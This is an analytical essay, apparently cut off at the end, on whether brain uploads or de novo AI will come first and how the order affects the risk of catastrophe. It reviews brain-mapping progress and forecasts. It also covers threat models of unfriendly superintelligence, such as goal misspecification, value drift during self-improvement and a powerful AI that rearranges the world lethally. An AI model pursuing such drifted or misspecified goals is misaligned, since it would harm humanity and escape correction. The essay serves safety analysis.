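# Uploads or AI First: How the Order of Arrival Changes the Risk of Unfriendly AI

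## Uploads, AI built from scratch, and why the order might matter

An upload, also known as a whole brain emulation, is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has made one, and *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a page from MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research, describes the process as still "hypothetical". Since the 1990s, a small number of economists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether uploads will arrive before or after artificial intelligence that surpasses people in general ability, and whether the order would change the odds of a catastrophe. Speeding up work on uploads might protect everyone if an uploaded person would be a safer kind of powerful mind to meet first, but it could do great harm if the research also helps people build dangerous AI.

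### What the terms mean

Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) describes how someone might make an upload. Scientists first learn how the state of each small unit of the brain, such as a nerve cell or a synapse between cells, changes with the signals it receives. They then take one brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole should respond to a given input as the original brain did. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program. Engineers could in principle upload a physicist without knowing how people do physics.

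Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* breaks the job into recording brain activity, reconstructing the brain's wiring, and building a digital model from both. The wiring map, a list of the neurons and the connections between them, is a connectome. A connectome is not yet an upload, because people also learn. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, a forum essay of 2026, accordingly reserves the term for a program that behaves as a human over long timescales. A simulation that is accurate for thirty seconds and cannot form a new memory would not count. (Whether an upload would feel anything is a further question. Hanson's description concerns behaviour, and so does most of the argument about risk.)

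De novo AI is artificial intelligence that people design or train without copying any individual's brain. Today's language models are the main example. They learn from text that millions of people wrote, but they aren't copies of any of those people's brains.

Neuromorphic AI falls between uploads and AI built from scratch because it borrows mechanisms from the brain without reproducing a person. The startup Flourish, for example, wants to build brain-inspired models that use far less power than language models do, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Researchers might get the mechanisms from a partial brain emulation (a working software model of some parts or functions of a brain) or from the knowledge needed to make one. The resulting system could have the brain's ability to learn without having any person's character.

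Friendly AI is AI that is far more capable than people and has goals that lead it to preserve and promote what people value. Unfriendly AI is just as capable but lacks such goals, whether from malice, indifference or a design error. Malice is the least of these concerns. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that an intelligence with goals rearranges the world to suit them, that a smarter one rearranges it more deeply, and that most rearrangements on a large enough scale would kill us. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Values already differ sharply between animal species, and the range of possible values is much wider than that. So a designer who wants a powerful AI to leave human arrangements standing has to choose its goals from a small part of that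 range.

### Why a mind in software could change things quickly

Salamon listed four ways digital minds could speed up change. She had AGI in mind, but all four apply to some degree to uploads.

The first is copying. Designing or scanning the first digital mind may take decades, but a copy costs only the hardware to run it. In Hanson's example, a human contract lawyer takes about twenty-five years to raise and train, whereas a copy of an uploaded lawyer can start work at once. Anyone who expects the copy to earn more than it costs has a reason to pay for it. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

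How fast this goes depends on how much computing power is available when the software arrives. Salamon's scenario of billions of copies assumes that hardware accumulates for a long time first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which the user djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 April 2026, gives a sceptical estimate that running one upload at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips. At a middle value of 20,000, the 40 million such chips forecast to exist worldwide at the end of 2026 would run about 2,000 uploads, enough to staff a large research institute but far too few for a population explosion. Each copy of a language model needs far less hardware, and developers already run these models in great numbers.

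The next mechanism is speed, since an owner can move an upload to a faster machine. The speed-up is the number of years of thinking that an upload does in one calendar year. Hanson considered a speed-up of about 260, at which an upload does five years of thinking in a calendar week. He assumed that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions a second. The 2026 estimate, after allowing for various ways to reduce the computation, is between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second, so high speeds now seem to need several hundred times more computing power than he assumed. Only the upload's thinking speeds up, so, as Hanson observed, computers seem slow and the Earth seems large to a fast upload.

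Salamon's third mechanism is easier coordination. Copies start with the same memories and aims, which removes much of the bargaining and suspicion that slow human organisations down. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that selection would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such groups might override human values, or might solve global problems that separate people and states cannot. But copies might not get along. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly, since an upload with a million duplicates has a strong reason to make itself different.

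The last is self-improvement, where the two sorts of mind differ. If human researchers can design an AI that matches them at research, that AI can design its own successor, and the process may quickly lead to AIs beyond the human range. An upload would find self-improvement harder because its "source code" is a brain, which did not evolve to be easy to edit. Salamon compared it to spaghetti code. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, and experimenters could do the same with uploads, restoring a saved copy when a change went badly and duplicating any version that worked.

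An upload can also make things better or worse by building AI instead of modifying its own brain. Salamon argued that if human researchers can design AGI, simulated humans can design it faster, so a world with uploads is not stable. The second transition is the arrival of superintelligent AI in a world that already has uploads. Getting uploads first changes who has to face the danger from AI and how much time they have, but it does not remove the danger.

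### The case for putting uploads first

The LessWrong user inklesspen made an early, plain case for uploading first in a post of 1 March 2010, the oldest in the site's *Whole Brain Emulation* index. Inklesspen feared that friendly AI is much harder to build than unfriendly AI, and perhaps too hard to finish in time. He or she proposed uploading instead, because many reasonably stable and sane minds already exist, and copying one doesn't require a theory of morality. A decent uploaded person, thinking faster and then improving the computers she runs on, would give people much of what they hoped to get from friendly AI. She might progress more slowly than a machine built for the purpose, but inklesspen counted this as an advantage because people would have longer to notice trouble and stop it.

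The post then compares two worlds. In one, the best scientists build an AI they believe is friendly, examine it as well as they can, and connect it to the Internet. In the other, they upload a thousand engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. Some of the thousand may be sociopaths, but the rest can restrain them, and the public understands the danger of a sociopath in power far better than that of a badly specified goal.

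This argument has some merit, because people have long experience of judging one another and no comparable experience with artificial minds. Salamon made the point in practical terms in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, an abstract for a 2011 conference, suggesting that psychologists could help choose the candidates for uploading and that lawmakers could prepare institutions for them before the technology exists.

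The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because it sets one AI against a thousand uploads, and much of the safety comes from their number. If the first project uploads one person and runs him at high speed, nobody can restrain him. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports that Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote brain emulation, raised this worry about a solitary bad actor. Even a well-chosen group might change, since competition among copies could reward values that few people now hold.

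The argument also depends on the copy being accurate. A person's decency may depend on details of the brain that are hard to measure, and researchers who cannot measure them will be tempted to fill the gaps by training the software until it performs well. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* objects that training for performance is much easier than training for humanity, so each patch makes the result more capable and less like the person. The essay still accepts that a faithful upload would be, in a sense, an aligned general intelligence, one whose aims broadly fit ours. Djbinder's *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is more skeptical, holding that uploads are not obviously more trustworthy than AI.

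### An old poll and a long argument

Salamon reports an informal poll at a workshop of the Singularity Summit 2009, a conference on the future of AI, in which the vast majority of participants thought that emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI. This is weak evidence of what informed people think, because Salamon gives no head count, percentages or question wording. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on the subject and had probably read the same few authors. Nobody in 2009 had experience of an upload or a powerful AI, so they were reporting a shared intuition. That intuition also took the arrival of uploads for granted and left out the dangers that research toward them might create along the way.

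The debate predates the 2009 Summit poll. Hanson's 1994 paper dealt mostly with wages, population and politics among uploads, and hardly mentioned unfriendly AI. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a technical roadmap, which concluded that a human emulation was possible before mid-century if the technology kept improving and was funded. Inklesspen's post and Shulman's paper followed in 2010. Participants in a 2011 workshop became cautious because they thought the research would probably produce neuromorphic AI first. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2013) discussed the risks in an academic journal. On 17 August 2016 the LessWrong user AlexMennen posted about reaching superintelligence through emulation, and the Carboncopies workshop that Wiley describes revisited the debate in March 2019. On 3 November 2023 a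 LessWrong dialogue, *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, examined a researcher's plan to achieve human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The debate revived in 2026, with a new *State of Brain Emulation Report* in January, djbinder's sceptical post in April and the news of Flourish's $500 million in June. The essay on net harm, which cites that money as a warning, came later.

### Three questions that people run together

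Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once one asks which of these a writer is answering:

1. Which will come first if nobody intervenes?
2. Would the world be safer if uploads came first?
3. Is it wise to push research on uploads?

Someone can favour uploads on one of these questions and not on another. Hanson thought an upload transition was fairly likely to come before human-level AI, and he wanted to speed it up because he thought a delayed transition would be more sudden and more unequal. Salamon thought the world would probably be safer if uploads came first, but was least sure whether anyone could bring that about, and said only that accelerating the research was worth investigating. The essay on net harm supports a finished upload but opposes the usual research towards one. Djbinder expects AGI first, finds the safety case for uploads weak and doubts that early investment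 is worth the money.

Someone can believe it would be safer for uploads to come before AI and still oppose upload research, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if uploads come first and 50% if AI does, and uploads have a 5% chance of coming first. The overall risk is then 49%. A research programme that raises the 5% to 7% would, by itself, lower the risk to 48.6%. But suppose the programme also gives AI developers useful ideas, which raises the risk in the AI-first case from 50% to 51%. The overall risk is then about 49.5%, higher than it would be without the programme. With these numbers, the programme reduces overall risk only if it raises the AI-first risk by less than roughly 0.43 percentage points.

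## Which is likely to come first

The calculation in the last section gave uploads a 5% chance of arriving before advanced AI. That number was made up, but published forecasts also favour AI by a wide margin. Researchers mapped the nervous system of a worm with 300 neurons forty years ago, but they still have no working copy that learns. Companies already sell memos written by de novo AI for a few cents each. The main obstacle to uploads is a lack of biological measurements, many of which nobody yet knows how to make, rather than a lack of computing power.

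### Scanning a brain and tracing its wiring

Uploading a person requires preserving and scanning the brain, tracing its wiring, inferring how each cell and synapse behaves, running the resulting model, and testing whether it is still that person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how far researchers have got with each step.

Scanning destroys the brain, because technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph every section with an electron microscope. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show single synapses is about one cubic millimetre. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, and its images would fill some two billion terabytes. At present speeds, scanning one within ten years would take about 30,000 electron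 microscopes working in parallel.

Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. A technician soaks the tissue in a gel that swells until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Stains can then mark particular proteins, which look alike under an electron microscope. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder estimates that the best published version would need 900,000 microscope-years for a human brain, and that faster optics could cut this to 16,000, at a cost of perhaps $4 billion. (Many of the memo's costs are rough because they come from appendices that djbinder says the AI model Claude mostly wrote.) The lower figure combines the chemistry of one system with the speed of another. The fast system has so far worked only at a resolution too coarse for tracing wiring, and nobody has tried expansion microscopy at close to the scale of a human brain.

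Once the images exist, software follows each neuron from section to section and people correct its mistakes. In the human cubic millimetre, the software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Expert reviewers then spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the first release contained only 104 corrected cells. This step is improving fastest. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in a 2026 essay for Asimov Press that a Google program called PATHFINDER cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. Trained on thousands of corrected neurons, the program rejects joins that look biologically implausible.

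### Inferring how the cells behave

A finished wiring map would still leave out most of what the cells do. An image of a synapse shows its shape but very little about its receptors, which help to determine how strongly one neuron affects the next. In small animals, researchers can fill this gap by recording neurons at work and adjusting the model until it matches the recordings. This is hardly possible in humans, because the best probes have recorded about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery, and scanners that cover the whole brain average over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

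Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recordings of every neuron in a human brain are "permanently out of reach". Elsewhere they say this is only "likely", or limit the claim to current and near-future technology, but they give physical as well as ethical reasons for it and don't rely on a breakthrough in their plans. They want researchers to measure everything in worms, flies and young fish, learn the rules that predict a cell's behaviour from its structure, and apply them to larger brains that nobody can fully record.

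The evidence on whether this can work is mixed. Holler and colleagues (2021) found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, so some of the missing information is visible in the scan. But Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head, measured the effect across 23,433 pairs of cells, and found that signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested. Neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. A wiring map does not show these chemicals, and most current models ignore them.

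Learning is harder still. As djbinder observes, biologists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds. But a synapse strengthens over hours through a process that depends on gene activity and protein production, and nobody can watch that process at full resolution in a working brain because the sharpest methods kill the tissue. Experimenters could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, and destroy them at set times to read their state. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and 100 million measurements $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be needed.

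Small errors in the model could matter a great deal. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory formation and antidepressants alter emotional responses, and both act on the kind of mechanisms the model would have to copy. An upload with slightly wrong rules might talk like the original person on its first day but have a different temperament after a few months.

### Running the model and testing it

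The computing power an upload needs depends on how much biological detail matters, which is also unknown. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, as summarized by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimated that a human brain would require between 10^15 and 10^30 operations a second and between 5 × 10^15 and about 10^28 bits of storage, depending on the level of detail. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, does 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second, which is more than a thousand times the low estimate and about two trillionths of the high one. Colossus, xAI's AI cluster, could in theory reach 10^20 at low precision with its first 100,000 chips. Peak speeds have roughly tripled every two years, and at that rate machines would need about 42 more years to get from 10^20 to 10^30.

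The 2025 report gives two examples near the lower end of the range. The simpler model treats each neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and includes synapses that weaken with use and recover over short periods. Running the more detailed model of a human brain in real time takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, about the combined speed of eight El Capitan supercomputers. Neither model can form a lasting memory, so neither would be an upload even if every parameter were right.

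Brain models can't use the circuits in AI chips that specialise in matrix arithmetic, and without them djbinder estimates that the richer model would need about 200,000 chips. The total falls to the 10,000 to 40,000 chips mentioned earlier if the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. Memory then becomes the limit, because djbinder puts the state of all the synapses at 3 to 5 petabytes, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips at 80 gigabytes each. Most of djbinder's range, including the middle value of 20,000, therefore works only if someone finds a more compact way to store the state. The largest AI companies could still reach these numbers, so if this level of detail is enough, hardware won't delay uploads.

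Researchers at Fudan University in China have already run a model of the human brain with all 86 billion neurons, using 14,012 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They had no wiring map, so they estimated the connections from scans of one researcher's brain, which were far too coarse to show individual cells. After they tuned the model, its activity in the regions that received input matched the real scans with a correlation above 0.98, even though it contained almost none of the person's actual wiring. A near-perfect match to a brain scan is therefore very weak evidence that anyone has copied a brain.

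Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style well, but if a friend asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

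Researchers now have a proper test for models of the young zebrafish brain. The ZAPBench benchmark gives a model 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish and scores how well it predicts the next 30 seconds. Nobody could build the same test for a person, because such recordings can't be made of a human brain. Friends and relatives could question the upload, and psychologists could compare it with old test results, but the scan would have destroyed the original brain, which is the only thing that could settle a dispute. Checking that the upload learns and changes as the person would have done might take months or years.

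### What researchers have managed in animals

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 300 neurons. The first map of its wiring, assembled from several worms, appeared in 1986 after fifteen years of work. Researchers have since made about ten more, each from a single animal. Recordings of neural activity lag far behind the maps, and the best cover about half the neurons for minutes at a time. A program trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict their neural activity for about 20 seconds. The most advanced simulation of the whole animal, BAAIWorm, has a simulated body that crawls in a realistic zigzag. However, it does not copy any particular worm, and it cannot learn because the strengths of its synapses never change.

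The adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of a female fly's brain with over 50 million synapses. Checking the map by hand took 33 person-years. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model. They used the same simple formula for every neuron and fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. They set that number so that sugar on the taste cells made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then stimulated other cells in the model and compared the results with experiments on live flies. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct.

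That is a remarkable score for a model with one adjustable number, and it's the best evidence so far that wiring carries much of what matters. The test covered two circuits, however, and both were already well studied. The model's neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, and it leaves out the direct electrical connections between cells and nearly all the slower chemical signals. (Shiu is also a co-author of the 2025 report, which discloses that he holds equity in the brain-emulation company Eon Systems.)

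A digital fly that moves like a real one is therefore not enough to show that a fly has been uploaded. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a detailed simulated body and trained an ordinary artificial neural network to control it. Their fly walks, turns sharply in the air and steers through winding trenches, but the network doesn't use any fly's wiring. A model that does use the wiring map combines one animal's connections with electrical properties measured in others, so it does not copy an individual. Zanichelli and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had simulated a fly brain with all its neurons active, even at their resting levels, and in April 2026 djbinder still judged emulation of the whole animal out of reach.

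A person has about 614,000 times as many neurons as a fly (86 billion divided by 140,000). A human map would take about 20 million person-years if each neuron needed only as much checking as a fly's, but human neurons need more. At 3.5 hours each, checking them would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years of 2,000 hours. PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving, if it carried over to human tissue, would reduce this to nearly 2 million person-years. To finish in ten years, a team of 1,000 would have to cut the remaining work by a further factor of about 190. The jump from fly to human is also larger than neuron counts suggest, because a human brain has over three million times as many synapses as the fly map and about thirty million times the volume, and the cost of scanning grows with volume.

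The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Schons calculates in his Asimov Press essay that mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of one cent per neuron. The cost fell by a factor of 165 over the past four decades, and it would have to fall by a further factor of 10,000.

Work on mice shows how far brain mapping has progressed in mammals. The MICrONS consortium, funded by the American intelligence agencies' research arm, recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over 14 sessions, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, or 0.2% of the mouse's brain. The block holds about 120,000 neurons, and software has detected 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025 people had checked and corrected the tracings of the long output fibres of just over 1,700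 neurons. The next projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, but changes in American research funding in early 2025 seem to have disrupted one of the largest of them.

### Can engineers copy what they don't understand?

The best reason to expect uploads first is Hanson's comparison of uploading to porting software. If copying a brain needs no theory of intelligence, steady spending on microscopes and chips could be enough. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now think human emulation is a matter of "when, not if".

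But a programmer who ports software has to know what each instruction does in the old language, and neuroscientists understand many of the brain's fast processes but few of its slow ones. So emulation does need a theory, though it is a theory of cells and synapses, and work on the worm suggests that developing one takes a long time.

Schons fairly replies that the worm is hard to record because it never keeps still. Its head swings nearly twice its own width each second and its body twists into loops, so tracking software loses the neurons. Some larger animals are easier in this respect. But Schons thereby concedes that a wiring map was not enough and that what was missing was recordings, which will be scarcer in humans than in any of the laboratory animals.

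Well-funded brain simulation projects have fallen short before. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over a decade. State of Brain Emulation 2025 (2025), a web page that Schons wrote to accompany the report, concedes that several of the original goals "proved harder to reach than expected". It argues that conditions have since changed, because in 2005 there wasn't a single computational model of a worm. That is an overstatement, since the report cites a 1991 model of the worm's movement, but nobody in 2005 had a map of an insect's brain. Blue Brain had to guess its wiring by using software to connect model neurons whose branches came close together, so its record is better evidence about starting without data than about emulation with good data.

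The argument from engineering has another weakness, because modern AI doesn't need a theory of intelligence either. The contrast with emulation made sense when people expected to write AI by hand. Developers of language models instead adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and they understand the result poorly. They can train it on text, which costs little to obtain and is already digital, while emulation needs measurements from brains.

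### The forecasts side by side

No two of these forecasts describe the same event.

| Source | Forecast | What would count as arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Schons, for Asimov Press | A mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A convincing model of a generic human brain |
| Allen Institute | Likely a few decades away | A human brain emulated in a computer |
| Bradley and Saad | Perhaps not for decades, "if ever" | A fine-grained emulation of a human brain |
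| djbinder, on AI | Within 20 years, probably 5 to 10 | AGI, without a precise test |
| djbinder, on uploads | At least about a year after AGI | An emulation of a particular person |

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) only briefly mentions when uploads might arrive. Schons gives the only forecast that names a decade, and he describes it as optimistic. He expects the first human emulations to be generic, without any one person's memories or character, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. He treats copying an individual as a further and more speculative step, so an upload in the sense used here would come after the late 2040s even if his dates were right.

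The first two rows aren't independent, since an Allen Institute scientist helped write the report that Schons led. People who work on emulation might lean towards early dates, but even their dates fall later than most of djbinder's range for AGI, which is some evidence that AI will come first. The AI forecast is one forum writer's expectation, and someone with a stricter definition of "AGI" would choose a later year. Djbinder adds that nearly everyone who has thought about the matter expects AI first, and Hanson's opposite view dates from long before language models existed.

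Present spending also suggests that AI will come first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. djbinder puts its funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, against hundreds of billions for AI. Customers already pay for AI at every stage of its development. A leading language model writes a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. One upload would need an estimated 20,000 chips, costing about $40,000 an hour, and would take several hours to write the same memo. Those chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading language model. Djbinder accepts that funding on the scale of AI's would bring uploads meaningfully closer, but doubts that anyone will provide it in time.

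A toy calculation with made-up inputs shows how much would have to change for uploads to be likely to come first. Suppose uploads are impossible for 20 years and then have a constant yearly chance of arriving, with an average wait of 60 more years. Suppose AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving from today, with an average wait of 15 years. The chance that AI is still missing after 20 years is e^(−20/15), or 26%. If it is, uploads come first with probability (1/60) ÷ (1/60 + 1/15), or 20%. Multiplying the two gives uploads about a 5% chance of coming first overall. Halving the 60-year wait raises this to 9%, and halving the initial 20 years instead raises it to 10%. Doing both raises it to 17%, as does leaving uploads alone and doubling the average wait for AI, so in either case AI still comes first about five times in six.

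### Uploads that AI develops

AI might also invent uploads. Bradley and Saad point out that AI can already automate parts of emulation research, and that if AI greatly increases the supply of skilled research labour, uploads could come much sooner than current progress suggests.

djbinder tries to work out how soon, on the assumption that superintelligent AI exists and does all the thinking. Tracing neurons then costs almost nothing, and what remains is physical work that has to happen in order. The AI must learn the rules that neurons follow, check them on whole mouse brains, and only then scan a person, since a scan that misses some important molecule destroys the brain for nothing. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature. Preparing a human brain takes several weeks however many robots help. If simulations replace most of the laboratory work, everything succeeds at the first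 attempt and someone spends about $10 billion on equipment, the whole programme might take six months. Djbinder thinks more than a year is likelier, and a cautious team might want to try monkeys before people.

Schons doubts that AI will help so much. In his Asimov Press essay he argues that emulation has dozens of interdependent steps, that chemistry limits the speed of many of them, and that the skills take years of laboratory practice. He seems to have in mind tools that speed up parts of existing laboratories, while djbinder has in mind a superintelligence that redesigns the whole process with money to spend. Both could be right, in which case AI would shorten the wait only modestly until it is very powerful, and then by a great deal.

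If it takes a superintelligence to build the first upload, the upload will arrive too late to affect whether that superintelligence is friendly, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that uploads will make AI safer. Uploads could still come before superintelligence if AI became good enough to do the neuroscience and then stopped improving for some years, probably because governments halted its development.

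Starting work on uploads early might not help much in that case. Djbinder estimates that twenty years of research before AGI, costing $3 billion in total, would save only about three months after AGI arrives, because capable AI would redo most of the work better. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that discovering how neurons change as they learn requires near-AGI. If the work on worms, flies and fish that the 2025 report recommends revealed this sooner, it could save much more time, although some of the findings might also help AI developers.

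Bradley and Saad imagine a world in which AI progress does stop. AI causes a series of disasters in the late 2030s, and governments ban any system more advanced than the best of 2030. Emulation catches up over several decades, and around 2080 a company makes its first emulation of a human brain, Emma, from scans of thousands of volunteers. Bradley and Saad offer the story as a setting for ethical questions, not as a prediction, but it fits the forecasts above fairly well. The pause has to last for decades, and at the end of it the company has only a blend of many people and is still far from being able to upload any one of them.

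## Why friendly AI may be harder to build than unfriendly AI

If AI arrives before uploads, as most of the forecasts have it, a great deal depends on what sort of AI it is. Inklesspen's case for uploading began from the fear that friendly AI is much the harder sort to build. Without that fear there is far less reason to prefer uploads, because developers could build friendly AI directly. The reasoning behind it usually runs like this:

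1. A friendly AI has to do everything that a powerful AI does, and its goals also have to be good. So it can't be easier to build than a powerful AI with any goals at all.
2. Getting the goals right is a large piece of extra work.
3. Companies and governments reward builders for capability first, so work on goals starts later and gets less money.
4. Therefore people will be able to build unfriendly AI some time before they can build friendly AI.

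The claim that good goals are an added requirement is close to pure logic. Anyone who can build a friendly AI can build a powerful one, just as anyone who can build a red car can build a car. (It takes one small assumption to get from there to unfriendly AI, namely that a team able to give an AI good goals could also give it bad ones. This would fail if great intelligence always brought good goals with it, and the record of clever people gives little reason to expect that.)

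Friendly AI is at least as hard to build as unfriendly AI, because it needs good goals as well as power, but logic alone can't establish how much harder it is. Giving a powerful AI good goals might turn out to be as easy as painting a car red is for a factory that can already build the car. Suppose people learn to make AI powerful in year C and learn to give a powerful AI good goals in year G. Unfriendly AI becomes possible in year C, and friendly AI in whichever year is later, so the gap between them is max(C, G) − C, which is never negative. With invented dates, if C is 2035, the gap is 25 years if G is 2060 and zero if G is 2030. The size of the gap is an empirical question, because it depends on how hard the work on goals is and how much effort people put into it.

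A gap also does no harm unless somebody builds a powerful AI during it. They might do so knowingly, for money or military advantage, if no government stops them, or by mistake, because they wrongly think they have solved the problem of goals.

### What good goals would require

Yudkowsky (2006) worried about builders who mistakenly believe they know how to make a friendly AI. He wrote that not knowing how isn't deadly to people who know that they don't know. His draft became *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. It sorts the ways of getting an AI's goals wrong into two rough groups.

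A philosophical failure is an attempt to build the wrong thing. Yudkowsky's example is a programmer who sincerely believes in some political system, as many decent people believed in communism in the late nineteenth century, and programs an AI to bring it about. A good AI could correct its programmer's factual errors about astronomy or economics, but not this error, because the programmer specified the political system and left out its purpose, which was to make people happier and better off. Without that purpose, there is no standard for judging that the system has failed.

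A technical failure happens when the code doesn't do what its builder thinks it does. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, which he warns may be apocryphal, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 200 photographs, half with tanks and half without, trained the network on 100 of them, and found that it sorted the other 100 perfectly. But it failed when the Army used it. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

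Yudkowsky applied the lesson of the tank story to Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal. Under that proposal, machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and engineers would build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. While such a machine is weak, it can get smiles only by doing things people like. Yudkowsky asked what would happen once it was strong enough to fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard answered that the tank story doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general. By then he had also replaced the proposal with one in which people's agreement or disagreement corrects the machine's idea of happiness.

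Goals must also survive the AI's changes to its own code. Yudkowsky did not think this hopeless, since a person who doesn't want to kill would refuse a pill that made him enjoy killing, and an AI with good goals would have the same reason to keep them. But the AI could still change its goals by mistake. Chip designers guard against mistakes by having a computer check a formal proof that a design with 155 million transistors is correct, and Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could check its own changes in a similar way. He expected a worse outcome by default, as he explained in *What I Think, If Not Why*. Researchers with only shallow insight would build an AI that could improve itself, and its values would drift as it improved haphazardly. Once it became able to improve itself reliably, its values would stay wherever they had drifted to.

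A reply to Yudkowsky on the economics site Econlib (2016) calls "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason for worry, because no creature is automatically nice, including people. It argues that Yudkowsky needs to claim instead that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously nasty. The reply finds that claim plausible, but only because it expects many governments to make nasty AIs on purpose, and it considers this no scarier than the nasty governments that already exist.

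He is right that we can't infer the probability of bad goals from the wide range of possible ones, since developers don't pick goals at random. The comparison with governments is less convincing. A bad government has rivals about as strong as itself and needs soldiers and officials to carry out its orders. An AI much more capable than everyone else might not have to fear rivals or keep anyone's loyalty.

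### Wei Dai's thresholds

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on LessWrong, argued in 2011 that there must be some level of intelligence below which builders have practically no chance of making a friendly AI. People seem, at best, barely clever enough to build a superintelligence of any kind, and he thought it would be surprising if building a friendly one took no more intelligence than that.

He concluded that today's researchers would probably fail even with unlimited money, and might well produce an unfriendly AI in the attempt. He therefore leaned towards making cleverer researchers first, by cloning or embryo selection, or by uploading people and then enhancing them.

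Wei Dai offered this argument to spell out an intuition, and it is weaker than it first looks. Two unrelated thresholds would seldom coincide, but these two are related because a friendly AI needs everything that a powerful one needs. If giving an AI the right goals is the easier part of the job, then anyone intelligent enough to make it powerful is also intelligent enough to make it friendly, just as anyone who can build a car can build a red one. The two thresholds would then be identical. This is surprising only to a reader who already thinks that goals are hard, which is the point in dispute.

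Intelligence may also not be what's missing. One writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's organisation was later called, guessed that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, provided that they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against people building unfriendly AI, the easier kind. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that these improve much with IQ above about 140. Building a friendly AI might be only moderately hard with unlimited time, but it could be much harder to build one before anybody builds an unfriendly one. Cleverer researchers are only one of several ways to make that easier.

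Wei Dai also thought that the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI rises and then falls as the builders' intelligence increases, forming an inverted U. The risk is greatest in the middle because builders of low ability can't make anything powerful enough to be dangerous, and builders of very high ability get the goals right. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

| Ability of the builders | Chance that they build a powerful AI | Chance that it is friendly, if built | Chance of an accidental unfriendly AI |
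|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Middling | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| High | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| Very high | 99% | 97% | 3% |

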